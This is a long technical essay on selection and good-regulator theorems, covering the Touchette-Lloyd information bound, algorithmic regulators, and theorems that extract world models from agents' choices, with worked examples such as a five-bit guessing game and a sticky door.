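With a single bet at a known price, modelling profit is also closer to modelling rain than it sounds. The expected profit is the chance of rain in pence minus the price, so anyone who knows the price can work out one from the other. In general, though, a single utility can leave out much of the forecast. Two different forecasts for a week might make a picnic equally enjoyable on average, and a planner who remembers only that average cannot tell them apart. If the planner might also have to dry laundry, water a garden or sail a boat,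 remembering how well every option would turn out in every task preserves more of the forecast as tasks are added. Once the tasks are rich enough in Wentworth's sense, a memory that supports the best choice in all of them has to determine the posterior, whether its designer thinks of it as a model of utility or of the world.

The objection therefore works against anyone who infers a world model from excellent performance on one fixed task, but it does not refute the repaired theorem, whose fourth condition excludes that case. In reply, Wentworth accepted the student's criticism of the repaired version "at least somewhat". In the comments under the 2021 post, Wentworth had already called the repair a side-project of a harder question, which was when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment, "not just its black-box functionality".

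## Using selection theorems: information that good performance requires

The repaired theorem draws a conclusion about a regulator's memory from its performance. Wentworth expected many more results of this kind, and *Selection Theorems* (September 2021) proposed a research programme to look for them. Natural selection, neural network training and competition between firms all keep what performs well and discard what doesn't, and a selection theorem describes what the survivors have in common.

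### What a selection theorem assumes and concludes

The programme's goal is to find the "type signature" of an agent. The term comes from programming, where a function's type signature specifies the kinds of data it takes and returns. An agent's type signature covers its main components and how to represent them, what passes between the components and the environment, and how this description corresponds to physical parts such as neurons or network weights. A selection theorem assumes some of these, often implicitly, and derives others.

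*Some Existing Selection Theorems* includes the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet, as an example. Suppose many gamblers bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Those who stake everything on heads each time have the highest expected wealth, but nearly all of them go bankrupt within a few tosses. In the long run, wealth grows fastest, by about 2% per toss, for gamblers who stake 20% of their current wealth on heads each time. This stake maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth.

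For a given set of bets, the Kelly criterion describes how the winners bet. The best fraction of their money to stake is twice the chance of heads minus one, so an observer can work out the 60% chance of heads from the winners' stakes. But a gambler who stakes a fifth of their money out of superstition does just as well, so the conclusion is only about behaviour.

The repaired theorem was the programme's example of how to improve an existing result, because it filled "a giant gaping hole" in the original. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), however, Wentworth calls the repaired theorem's limit on memory "somewhat-artificial" and points out that the theorem doesn't include the selection process itself.

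Wentworth wanted to replace that limit with an argument about training. Any choice training builds into a system has to suit every environment the system might meet, while a choice the system makes later can depend on what it has observed. If the best choice varies a lot between environments, in ways the system could predict from its observations, the system does better by choosing later. Training should then favour systems that take in data and work out what to do. Nobody had turned this argument into a theorem, and Wentworth listed it as a promising project.

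Wentworth also thought that future theorems should be about broad optima, meaning designs that small changes do little to damage. Evolution and training can't easily find a good design if every design close to it fails. Theorems about broad optima might lead to conclusions about structure. For example, if a system consists of modules that exchange little information, many changes inside one module don't affect the rest, so a good modular design should be close to many other good designs.

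That is plausible, but Wentworth's supporting calculation implies the opposite. Near an optimum with two parameters, let *a* and *b* measure how quickly performance falls as each parameter changes, and let *c* measure how much the parameters interact. The area of the region of good designs is proportional to 1/√(*ab* − *c*²). Interaction makes *ab* − *c*² smaller, as Wentworth correctly notes, and this makes the optimum broader, but Wentworth concludes that the optimum is broadest when there is little interaction. With *a* = *b* = 1, raising *c* from 0 to 0.9 makes the region about 2.3 times as large, because a change in one parameter can then compensate for a change in the other. The informal argument for modules may still hold, but it needs different mathematics.

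### The agent structure problem

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, which researchers now call the agent structure problem. Wentworth gives a more specific version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), based on a statement for which Thomas Kwa had offered a prize. Suppose a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states. The task is to prove or disprove that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process.

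Lookup tables are an obvious difficulty for inferring a system's structure from its behaviour, because a table could produce the same behaviour without that structure. Altair, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), suggests excluding them by limiting the length of the program. A table that covers every sequence of 30 yes-or-no observations needs more than a billion rows, while a program that computes the same responses might be short. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives a minimum amount of agent structure based on a system's size, how long it ran and how well it performed. Altair uses "agent structure" to mean a world model, a planning module and a representation of values.

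The environments would also have to be varied. In a maze without loops, anyone who keeps to the left-hand wall will reach the exit, and this rule involves nothing like an agent. Altair admits that the proposal is not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined.

Limiting a program's length might rule out lookup tables without guaranteeing separate parts for modelling and planning. One commenter under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* sketched a program that starts with a plan, then repeatedly samples possible world models and adjusts the plan to suit them. It ends up with the same plan as a program that first settles on its beliefs about the world and then searches for the best action, but its memory never holds those overall beliefs. Another reader replied that such a program still does some modelling. The commenter accepted that it would generally need more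 computation, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient programs do keep modelling and planning separate.

Readers also looked for systems that steer the world without a model. A virus can make most of a population cough, and a script that exploits an unknown security flaw can take over thousands of computers without further input from its author. The usual reply was that neither is robust, because people develop immunity and engineers patch the flaw. Natural selection was harder to dismiss because it adapts to almost anything, and the participants could not agree on whether it has a world model.

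Much of the current work comes from Dovetail, a small research group led by Altair and Harwood. According to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the first fellowship had four fellows and ended with research results still to come. Dovetail then won a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists it among 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Martin Biehl, who helped prove the theorem under which beliefs can be ascribed to doorstops, has another of the 15. Dovetail used its grant to offer ten-week fellowships in graduate-level mathematics, with a possible extension to a year (Dovetail, 2025), and ran another fellowship in 2026.

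### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Dovetail's researchers have built most directly on a bound from the physics of control that has nothing to do with AI. Touchette and Lloyd first stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* in 2000, 21 years before Wentworth's programme began, and gave a new proof in 2004. Their work follows the tradition of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that uses information about gas molecules to make a gas more orderly.

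Let S be the state before the regulator acts, R the action and Z the state afterwards. The regulator's success is the drop in entropy, H(S) − H(Z). A policy is blind if its actions are independent of S, such as "always do the same thing" or "toss a coin", and sighted if its actions depend on S. Control engineers call blind policies open-loop control.

Entropy can fall without any help from information. If a valley funnels every marble to the same spot, the marbles' final position is certain whatever anyone does. The theorem therefore needs a baseline, B, which is the largest drop in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from *any* starting distribution. For every policy,

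H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S; R),

where I(S; R) is the mutual information between the state and the action. Each bit of improvement beyond the baseline requires at least one bit of information about the state.

The proof treats a sighted policy as a mixture of blind ones. H(S|R) is the average uncertainty that remains about the state once an observer knows the action, and H(Z|R) is the same quantity for the outcome.

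1. Take one action, r, and consider only the rounds in which the policy chooses it. In those rounds the states follow the posterior p(S|r). The outcomes have exactly the distribution that a blind policy would produce if it always chose r and the states had started out with the distribution p(S|r).
2. B limits every blind policy from every starting distribution, so the drop in entropy within those rounds is at most B.
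3. This holds for each action. Averaging over the actions, weighted by how often the policy uses them, gives H(S|R) − H(Z|R) ≤ B.
4. By the definition of mutual information, H(S|R) = H(S) − I(S; R). Knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Z) is at least H(Z|R). Putting these together gives the theorem.

The first step is also why B has to cover all starting distributions. Observing the state changes the distribution the policy faces, and the policy might do very well when it starts from the new one. A baseline that used only the original distribution would not account for this.

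Under the 1970 theorem, both the floating jetty and the one-button dishwasher count as models. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem correctly distinguishes them. If the jetty is held at a fixed height, each water level gives a different step up to the boat, so no blind policy can reduce the entropy, and B is 0. If the water level has eight equally likely values and the step never changes, the jetty's height must carry all 3 bits of information about the tide. The dishwasher's one cycle cleans every load, so B equals the entropy of the dirt, and the theorem doesn't require the dishwasher to have any information about the dirt.

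The Touchette-Lloyd theorem also covers imperfect regulators. A badly made jetty that leaves 1 bit of variation in the step must still carry at least 2 bits of information about the tide. The 1970 lemma doesn't apply to such a jetty, because the jetty isn't optimal. The theorem also doesn't need a simplicity condition, because it allows the policy to have any amount of randomness.

Touchette and Lloyd applied their bound to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If the uncertainty about a system's position doubles at every step whichever action the controller takes, the entropy rises by 1 bit per step under a blind controller. To keep the entropy constant, a controller must gather at least 1 bit per step about the system's position.

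### A game of guessing five bits

*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, works through a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and the player, who may or may not know which one it picked, enters a string. If the strings match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to minimize the output's entropy.

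A blind player can do little from this starting distribution. Always entering 11111 turns one more string into 00000, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to about 4.94. But B covers every starting distribution, and if the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, the same policy lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.

No blind policy can do better than this. Always entering 11111 only merges that string with 00000. The entropy lost is the probability that one of these two strings was picked, times the uncertainty about which one, so it is at most 1 bit. The same applies to any other fixed guess, and choosing guesses at random doesn't help because entropy is concave. B is therefore 1 bit.

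Suppose a player sees the first four digits and enters them followed by a 1. Half the strings end in 1, and the player turns all of these into 00000. The output is 00000 with probability 17/32 and each of 15 other strings with probability 1/32, so its entropy is 2.83 bits, a drop of 2.17 bits. The player's guesses carry 4 bits about the string, but an observer who sees only the computer's picks and outputs can conclude only that they carry at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits.

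A better test gives a better estimate. If the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1, the player always guesses correctly. The entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, and the theorem then guarantees 3 bits.

Changing the game can also improve the estimate. Suppose a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Blind guessing now tends to make the result worse, and the best blind policy yields no net improvement, so B is 0.

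| Effect of a wrong guess | Strings the computer picks from | Entropy before | Entropy after | B | Bits certified | Actual bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is the original string | All 32 | 5 | 2.83 | 1 | 1.17 | 4 |
| Output is the original string | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Output is a random string | All 32 | 5 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.52 | 4 |
| Output is a random string | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

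The second game also shows why a baseline that uses only the actual starting distribution fails. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability. A player who sees the string uses 1 bit of information to reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0. The best blind player guesses one of the two and raises the entropy to 3.48 bits, a drop of −2.48 bits. With that as the baseline, the theorem would limit the sighted player to a drop of −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but the sighted player's actual drop is 1 bit.

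An observer who also records the guesses can get a tighter bound by using H(Z|R) in place of H(Z). In the first game, with all 32 strings, this certifies 3.06 bits instead of 1.17. *Proof Explained* notes that this is of limited use, because someone who already has the player's actions can probably calculate the mutual information directly.

### Where the theorem is weak

The theorem can underestimate the information a player uses if an easier strategy was available, because it gives only the least information that could explain the result. Suppose one button on the computer turns every string into 00000. A blind player can always press it, so B is 5 bits and the minimum is zero for every player. That is correct for a player who presses the button, but the minimum is also zero for a player who ignores the button, reads all five digits and enters them correctly, even though that player's guesses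 carry 5 bits.

An observer also has to know the environment well to calculate B, since B depends on what every action would do in every state. This is easy for a player with a keyboard, but for a language model that answers questions from the public, nobody could list the states, let alone work out the best blind policy.

For most AI systems, the conclusion is already clear without the theorem. A self-driving car, for example, has cameras, so its steering clearly carries information about the road. The theorem would be more useful for a system that is supposed to be cut off from some source of information. If such a system's actions reduce entropy by more than B, it must be getting information about the state somehow.

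More information doesn't guarantee better regulation, either. If a player sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each, the guesses carry 5 bits of information about the string but never match it.

Finally, like the 1970 theorem, this one counts predictable outcomes as success even when they are bad. Measuring the gain in expected utility instead of the drop in entropy would address this but make the bound useless. The expected gain is an average over state-action pairs, so it can't exceed the gain from the best pair. A blind policy achieves that gain if it always takes the action in the best pair and the starting state is always the one in that pair. In the case of a safe, the baseline becomes the success of a burglar who always tries 4071 on safes that always open with 4071. No burglar can do better than that, so the bound never shows that success required any information.

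### Aiming for a particular outcome

In August 2026 a fellow at Dovetail proved a version for regulators with a goal, which is a distribution over outcomes. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the goal to the actual distribution of outcomes in each state, averaged over the states. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and is zero only if they are the same. If the goal is certain success, the loss in a given state is −log₂ of the probability of success.

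Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone has an errand to run. They can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The errand succeeds only if they go out with an umbrella on a rainy day or without one on a dry day.

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem cannot show that the person here uses any information, however well they do. A blind policy of always staying at home makes failure certain, so it reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, and no policy can reduce it further.

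The new theorem compares the person with a blind policy that is trying to achieve the same goal under the same weather. The best such policy is to toss a coin between taking the umbrella and leaving it. It succeeds half the time on both rainy and dry days, so its loss is 1 bit. The theorem has the form

L_blind ≤ L + I(S; R) + a correction,

where L is the policy's own loss and L_blind is the lowest loss of any blind policy. The correction disappears when L is zero. Someone who always dresses correctly must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather, which is all there is.

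The theorem needs the correction for policies that sometimes fail. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice about the umbrella on 1% of rainy days and 1% of dry days. The loss is 0.014 bits, so without the correction the theorem would require the person's choices to carry at least 0.986 bits of information about the weather. They carry only 0.919 bits. The correction makes the theorem less informative about policies with larger losses.

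The biggest practical improvement is that an observer can calculate the baseline. It uses the actual frequency of each state, not every possible starting distribution. A simple procedure finds it by starting with a blind policy that chooses all the actions equally often, then repeatedly giving more probability to the actions that help most in states where success is currently unlikely. Each step divides an action's chance of success in each state by the policy's current chance of success there, averages this ratio over the states, and multiplies the action's probability by the result. The fellow proved that this converges to the best blind policy and bounded the error at each step.

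In the umbrella example, the starting policy succeeds with probability 1/3 in either kind of weather. Taking the umbrella succeeds only in the rain, so its probability is multiplied by ½ × 1/(1/3) = 1.5 and rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The probability of leaving the umbrella behind also rises to 1/2, and the probability of staying at home falls to zero, so the procedure reaches the coin toss in a single step.

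The goal can also be a distribution with high entropy. A good poker player sometimes raises, sometimes calls and sometimes folds with the same hand, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. Closeness to the ideal mixture of actions is therefore a sensible measure of success in poker, whereas low entropy is not.

However, the measure heavily penalizes some policies. Someone who always takes an umbrella succeeds as often overall as someone who tosses a coin, but has an infinite loss because they never succeed on dry days. The theorem therefore suits goals where success matters in every state better than goals where only average success matters.

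### Replacing probability with description length

*The Algorithmic Regulator* treats the world W and the regulator R as two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, and it needs no probability distribution over states. It examines the string of bits that the world outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a thousand zeros, but printing the results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list of results. A regulator is good if it makes the world's output simpler. The improvement, Δ, is the complexity of the output with the regulator switched off minus its complexity with the regulator on.

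The counterpart of mutual information is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

which is the number of bits saved by describing the two programs together instead of separately. By definition, R "contains an internal model of W in the algorithmic sense" if M(W:R) is greater than zero, or equivalently if the shortest description of W becomes shorter for someone who already has R. (Both statements ignore differences that grow only logarithmically.) This is a version of the information sense of "world model". The paper says explicitly that R need not contain a working copy of W.

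The main theorem assumes that shorter programs are more probable, with each extra bit halving the probability. Let x be the regulated output, and let E be the fact that the unregulated output has the complexity it does. Then there is a constant C such that

P((W, R) | x, E) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ).

Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves the limit on the pair's probability, so Ruffini concludes in the paper that a large improvement makes a low M exponentially unlikely.

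The inequality is correct but doesn't support this conclusion. The paper notes that a sharper version has another factor, 2^(−K(R)), which it omits to keep the focus on M and Δ. But a regulator can't share more bits with the world than the regulator itself contains, so M is at most about K(R), and the extra factor cancels any advantage from a larger M. Every pair therefore has a probability of at most roughly C · 2^(−Δ), however much information the two programs share.

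Suppose a siren plays a random pattern of 1,000 bits unless someone turns it off, and the regulator presses the off switch. The output becomes all zeros, so Δ is about 1,000, but the regulator contains no information about the pattern and M is about zero. The theorem correctly gives this pair a tiny probability, because it involves one particular pattern out of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A regulator that stores the whole pattern and uses it to cancel the sound is no more probable. But the total probability of regulators that press the switch, summed over all patterns, is not small.

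This is also a counterexample to the paper's claim that the total probability of pairs whose M is at least k bits below Δ shrinks in proportion to 2^(−k). Like the one-button dishwasher, the off switch makes the outcome simple without having any information about what it is suppressing. Touchette and Lloyd's baseline accounts for such cases because it compares the regulator with what a blind policy could have done, rather than only with having no regulator.

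One attraction of the approach is that M can count what a regulator contains about the world's dynamics as well as its present state, because W is the whole program that runs the world, including its laws. But M could also count irrelevant similarities, such as a sorting routine that both programs happen to use.

### Doubts about the programme

In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth calls "selection theorems" a bad name and warns about proving theorems with the wrong concepts. If researchers define modularity badly, for instance, they may still be able to prove a theorem about it, but it will need overly strong assumptions to reach a weak conclusion.

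Financial markets show how this can happen. The coherence theorems are supposed to show that any system nobody can exploit through a series of trades behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Markets are very hard to exploit, so Wentworth looked for a market's utility function and found that in general there isn't one. The price at which a market will exchange Apple shares for Google shares depends on which traders have grown rich, but the theorems implicitly assume that a system has no internal state of this kind. Wentworth took this as a reason to improve the theorems. It is also a reason to be careful with any selection theorem that nobody has tested on a real system.

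A generally enthusiastic reviewer of *Selection Theorems* doubted that "agent" was the right concept. A language model that has only learned to predict text is powerful but doesn't fit the usual picture of an agent, so theorems about agents might miss the systems that matter most. The reviewer proposed asking what optimisation produces, whether or not the result is an agent.

The same reviewer hoped that selection theorems would do for AI safety what complexity theory does for algorithms. Any method of sorting *n* items by comparing pairs needs roughly *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem is already a result of this kind, since it holds for any regulator. But it doesn't constrain the regulator's internal structure, just as the sorting bound doesn't constrain how a programmer organises the code. The generality that makes these results attractive comes from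 ignoring what is inside the system. The repaired theorem does reach a conclusion about memory, but only by assuming that a separate, minimal memory exists.

The programme's proved results so far support the claim that good performance requires information about the *state*, but they do not yet show that a system has learned how its environment works. In the guessing game, a player who sees the whole string can win every time by copying it, without knowing what the computer does with the two strings. *Proof Explained* lists as open problems a theorem about policies that model the dynamics and a theorem for environments in which the policy must remember earlier states.

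The Dovetail fellow informally suggests a way to test knowledge of dynamics. Suppose a machine reliably solves Rubik's cubes, and an experimenter stops it from turning one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn, so a machine that knows how the cube works should still solve it, in at most three times as many moves. If the machine gets stuck, its earlier success was poor evidence that it knew how the cube works.

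## Using extraction theorems: recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent adapts well to enough changes in its environment, an outsider who knows what it would choose after each change can reconstruct the causes and effects that matter to its success. For a cube-solving machine, one such change would be preventing it from turning one face. A 2025 theorem gives a similar result for changes to the agent's goals instead of its environment. Both results are peer-reviewed and come closest to the popular claim that capable systems contain world models, but they establish only that a model can be extracted from the agent's choices.

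### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes a single decision, perhaps after seeing some of the variables, and its payoff depends on the decision and the state of the environment.

An experimenter can change the environment by setting a variable to a certain value, shifting its value, or hiding one of the agent's inputs. The experimenter can also pick one of several changes at random, with known probabilities. The agent is told which change or mixture it faces and must make its decisions without retraining. Those decisions must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far the agent's expected payoff can fall below the best possible.

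If the agent decides optimally after every change and every mixture, its decisions determine the diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff, including those the agent never observes.

The proof uses the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor scores a point for correctly saying whether a patient has an infection. An outsider wants to know how likely people are to catch the infection from sharing a room with a carrier. The true answer is 20%. The outsider tells the doctor that with probability q the patient has shared such a room, and that otherwise the patient certainly has the infection. The chance of infection is then 1 − 0.8q, so the doctor should answer "infected" until q reaches 0.625 and "healthy" after that. The outsider sees the doctor switch at 0.625 and can calculate the chance of catching the infection from a shared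 room as 1 − 0.5/0.625 = 0.2. The full proof repeats this for each arrow in the diagram, starting from the payoff.

The direction of the arrows matters too. Infections make patients cough, so past records show that coughs and infections occur together, but the same records would fit a world in which coughing caused the infection. If a nurse gives everyone a cough suppressant, a doctor who knows that coughs are only a symptom will stop treating the absence of a cough as a sign of health, but a doctor who has learned only the correlation will continue to do so and miss infections.

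For agents that are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the diagram may omit the weakest causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to decide well after any of these changes. They describe their result as "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem".

The theorem requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves, which excludes the one-button dishwasher. It also fails for a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but never their average. Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff. Diagnosis meets this condition, but solving a cube doesn't, because every turn changes the cube. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn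 Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents that do affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and handles tools. Its procedure for extracting the model can also use causal knowledge the outsider already has.

An online commentary, *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, objects that real agents don't receive a description of each change and have to detect it with their own senses. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the assumption is unnatural, but replied that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so an agent that manages it must know at least as much. This reply is logically sound, but it may not apply to many agents, because some of the changes in the theorem hide the agent's inputs, and an agent that can't see anything and hasn't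 been told about the change can't adapt to it.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of every transition probability P_ss′(a), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

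The simplest goals require the agent to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and they can also require a particular action. A sequence consists of several such subgoals in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also allow several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger.

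The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 10% succeeds at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, how it was trained or whether its preferences are rational.

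For any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy fully determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When δ is much smaller than 1 and n is much larger than 1, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n), so the world model recovered from a nearly optimal agent is more accurate than the first formula implies. The first formula also covers bad agents. Even if δ is 90%, the error can be arbitrarily small, provided that the agent maintains that δ on deep enough goals.

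An agent needs to know less under this theorem than under the 2024 one. Suppose that whenever a door opens, a light comes on in the same step. A robot can achieve every goal in this building by knowing that the two events happen together, without knowing whether the door switches on the light or the light's circuit releases the door. If someone removes the bulb, the robot needs to know which it is, because the door still opens only in the first case. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

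### Extracting a probability of 0.3

Suppose a warehouse robot has to push a sticky door that opens on 30% of attempts. An outsider who doesn't know this number can find it from the robot's choices:

1. Pick a number k between 0 and 100, and give the robot a goal with two halves. Either its first action is to push, and then the door opens *at most k times* in the next 100 tries, or its first action is to wait, and then the door opens *more than k times*.
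2. Look only at the first action. It commits the robot to one half of the goal, because no run of events can satisfy both.
3. Start at k = 0 and raise k until the robot switches from waiting to pushing. Call this value k*.
4. Estimate the chance that the door opens as k*/100.

The robot has no deadline and can always return to the door, so its skill at getting around doesn't limit its chance of success. That chance depends only on how often the door opens in 100 tries, which follows a binomial distribution. The best policy is to commit to the more likely half, so an optimal robot switches at the median number of openings.

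When k is 29, the chance of at most 29 openings is 46.2% and the chance of more is 53.8%, so the robot waits. When k is 30, the chance of at most 30 openings is 54.9%, so the robot pushes. The outsider's estimate is therefore 30/100 = 0.3, which is exactly right. (The paper's written-out algorithm subtracts half a try from k*, which gives 0.295.)

An imperfect robot can choose wrongly only when the two halves are nearly equally likely. If δ is 50%, its chance of success must be at least half the best possible. The robot must wait when k is below 28 and push when k is above 31, but it may do either when k is from 28 to 31. The switch from waiting to pushing therefore comes somewhere from 28 to 32.

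Each try uses two subgoals (one for pushing the door and one for what happens next) and the first action adds one more, so 100 tries need a goal of depth 201. For a true probability of 0.3, the theorem's bound and the largest error that could actually occur are:

| Tries | Goal depth | Failure rate δ | Error bound in the theorem | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 10% | 0.153 | 0 |
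| 10 | 21 | 50% | 0.205 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 201 | 10% | 0.048 | 0 |
| 100 | 201 | 50% | 0.065 | 0.02 |

The theorem's bound is loose because the proof uses an inequality that holds for any distribution with the same spread. Even a robot with a δ of 90% would have to switch somewhere from 24 to 36.

The method is weak on rare events. If the door traps the robot on one push in 1,000, the chance of no accident in 100 pushes is about 90%. A good robot therefore commits to "at most 0 accidents", and the outsider estimates the risk as zero. At depth 201 and a δ of 10%, the theorem's bound on this error is 0.0033, more than three times the actual risk. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn transitions this rare, but a safety team might care about them most.

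The goals in the proof are also unusual. After its first action, the robot only has to keep returning to the door and pushing. The outsider learns about the door only from the robot's choice between two bets on it. Competence at these goals is therefore almost the same as correctly answering questions about how likely the door is to open, which makes the theorem less surprising than it first sounds. An agent that reliably fetches parcels hasn't shown that it can answer such questions. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only n of these goals for each transition, and they expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also work. That is plausible, but each set would need its own proof.

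### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about *myopic* agents, which are optimal only for goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. No procedure can use such an agent's choices to narrow down any transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

To act optimally, a myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead to the states it wants. Suppose the robot has to get through the door at the next step, and it pushes instead of pulling. If the robot is acting optimally, its choice shows that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but not how likely either is to work. Pushing and pulling could both work 1% of the time or both work 99% of the time, and either choice would be optimal in both cases.

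Conant and Ashby's regulator acts in a single round, so it also makes only short-sighted decisions. The doctor in the 2024 example makes a single decision too, but it reveals a probability because the outsider could compare the unknown chance of infection with a known mixing probability. In the 2025 theorem, counting repeated tries serves the same purpose, but a goal for the next step involves no repeated tries to count.

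### The experiment with planning agents

Richens and colleagues tested extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained the agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each of 11 lengths. They then extracted a model from each agent using goals of different maximum depths. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included:

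| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none of them met the theorem's condition for any δ below 100%. Extraction still worked reasonably well for agents whose *average* failure rate was low, and the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth the agents could handle, as in the theorem's bound. This is encouraging because a real agent will probably do very badly on at least a few goals.

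However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used the estimates to choose its actions. The extraction procedure had no access to these estimates, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the procedure can recover a model from choices alone. But it gives no evidence that agents without a built-in model develop one.

The results also suggest that the procedure recovered the agents' own models, including their errors. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 barely reduced the error, while more training data reduced it a lot. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps give about 100 tries at each. Estimating a 20% chance from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the lowest error in the table. Most of the remaining error was therefore probably in the agents' models.

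### Random agents and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. Cifuentes, another Dovetail researcher, removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

For agents that act at random, the outsider looks for the point where pushing becomes more likely than waiting as the first action. This works only if δ is below 50%, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose its first action always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choice gives no information about the door. The error bound is also larger. For the sticky door, with 100 tries and a δ of 10%, it is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for a robot that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a fast method that uses random choices relies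 on simpler mathematics than the corresponding method without them.

The same bound holds when states are hidden, even if they all look identical to the agent, so a robot that can't tell where it is must still "know" the building. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains that a robot that wanders and acts at random will eventually push the door 100 times, which is as good as going straight there if there is no deadline. Its only real decision is which half of the goal to commit to at the start. The robot can even succeed without ever finding out that it has, because the goals refer to the true states.

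The result depends on this way of setting goals. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know any transition probabilities. It remains an open problem what an agent must know to achieve goals about its own observations. Cifuentes also warns that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

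Cifuentes's third result uses simpler goals. Written out in full, the goal for 100 pushes of the door lists all of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes needs only two sequences per goal, as in "the door opens 30 times in a row, or it fails 100 times in a row". The experiment by Richens and colleagues used similar goals. For agents that don't randomise and have a δ below 50%, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n. For a fixed δ above zero, this is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

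For the sticky door, an optimal robot prefers 29 openings in a row to 100 failures in a row, but prefers the 100 failures to 30 openings. Taking about 29.5 openings as the point where the two are equally likely gives an estimate of 0.299 for the door's chance of opening, which is very close to the truth. But each of these outcomes has less than one chance in a quadrillion, so no realistic number of trials would show whether the robot meets the regret bound. In the original goals, one half always has at least a 50% chance of success, so an observer could measure how well the robot does. The simpler goals therefore require the robot to handle fewer goals, but to judge extremely unlikely events more accurately.

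### Encoded in the policy or represented inside

The conference proceedings list the paper as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*. The latest version replaces "need" with "contain" in the title and adds a fourth author, but the claim in its abstract is the same. One text of the paper includes the claim that general agents "are" world models, which recalls the wording of Conant and Ashby's title.

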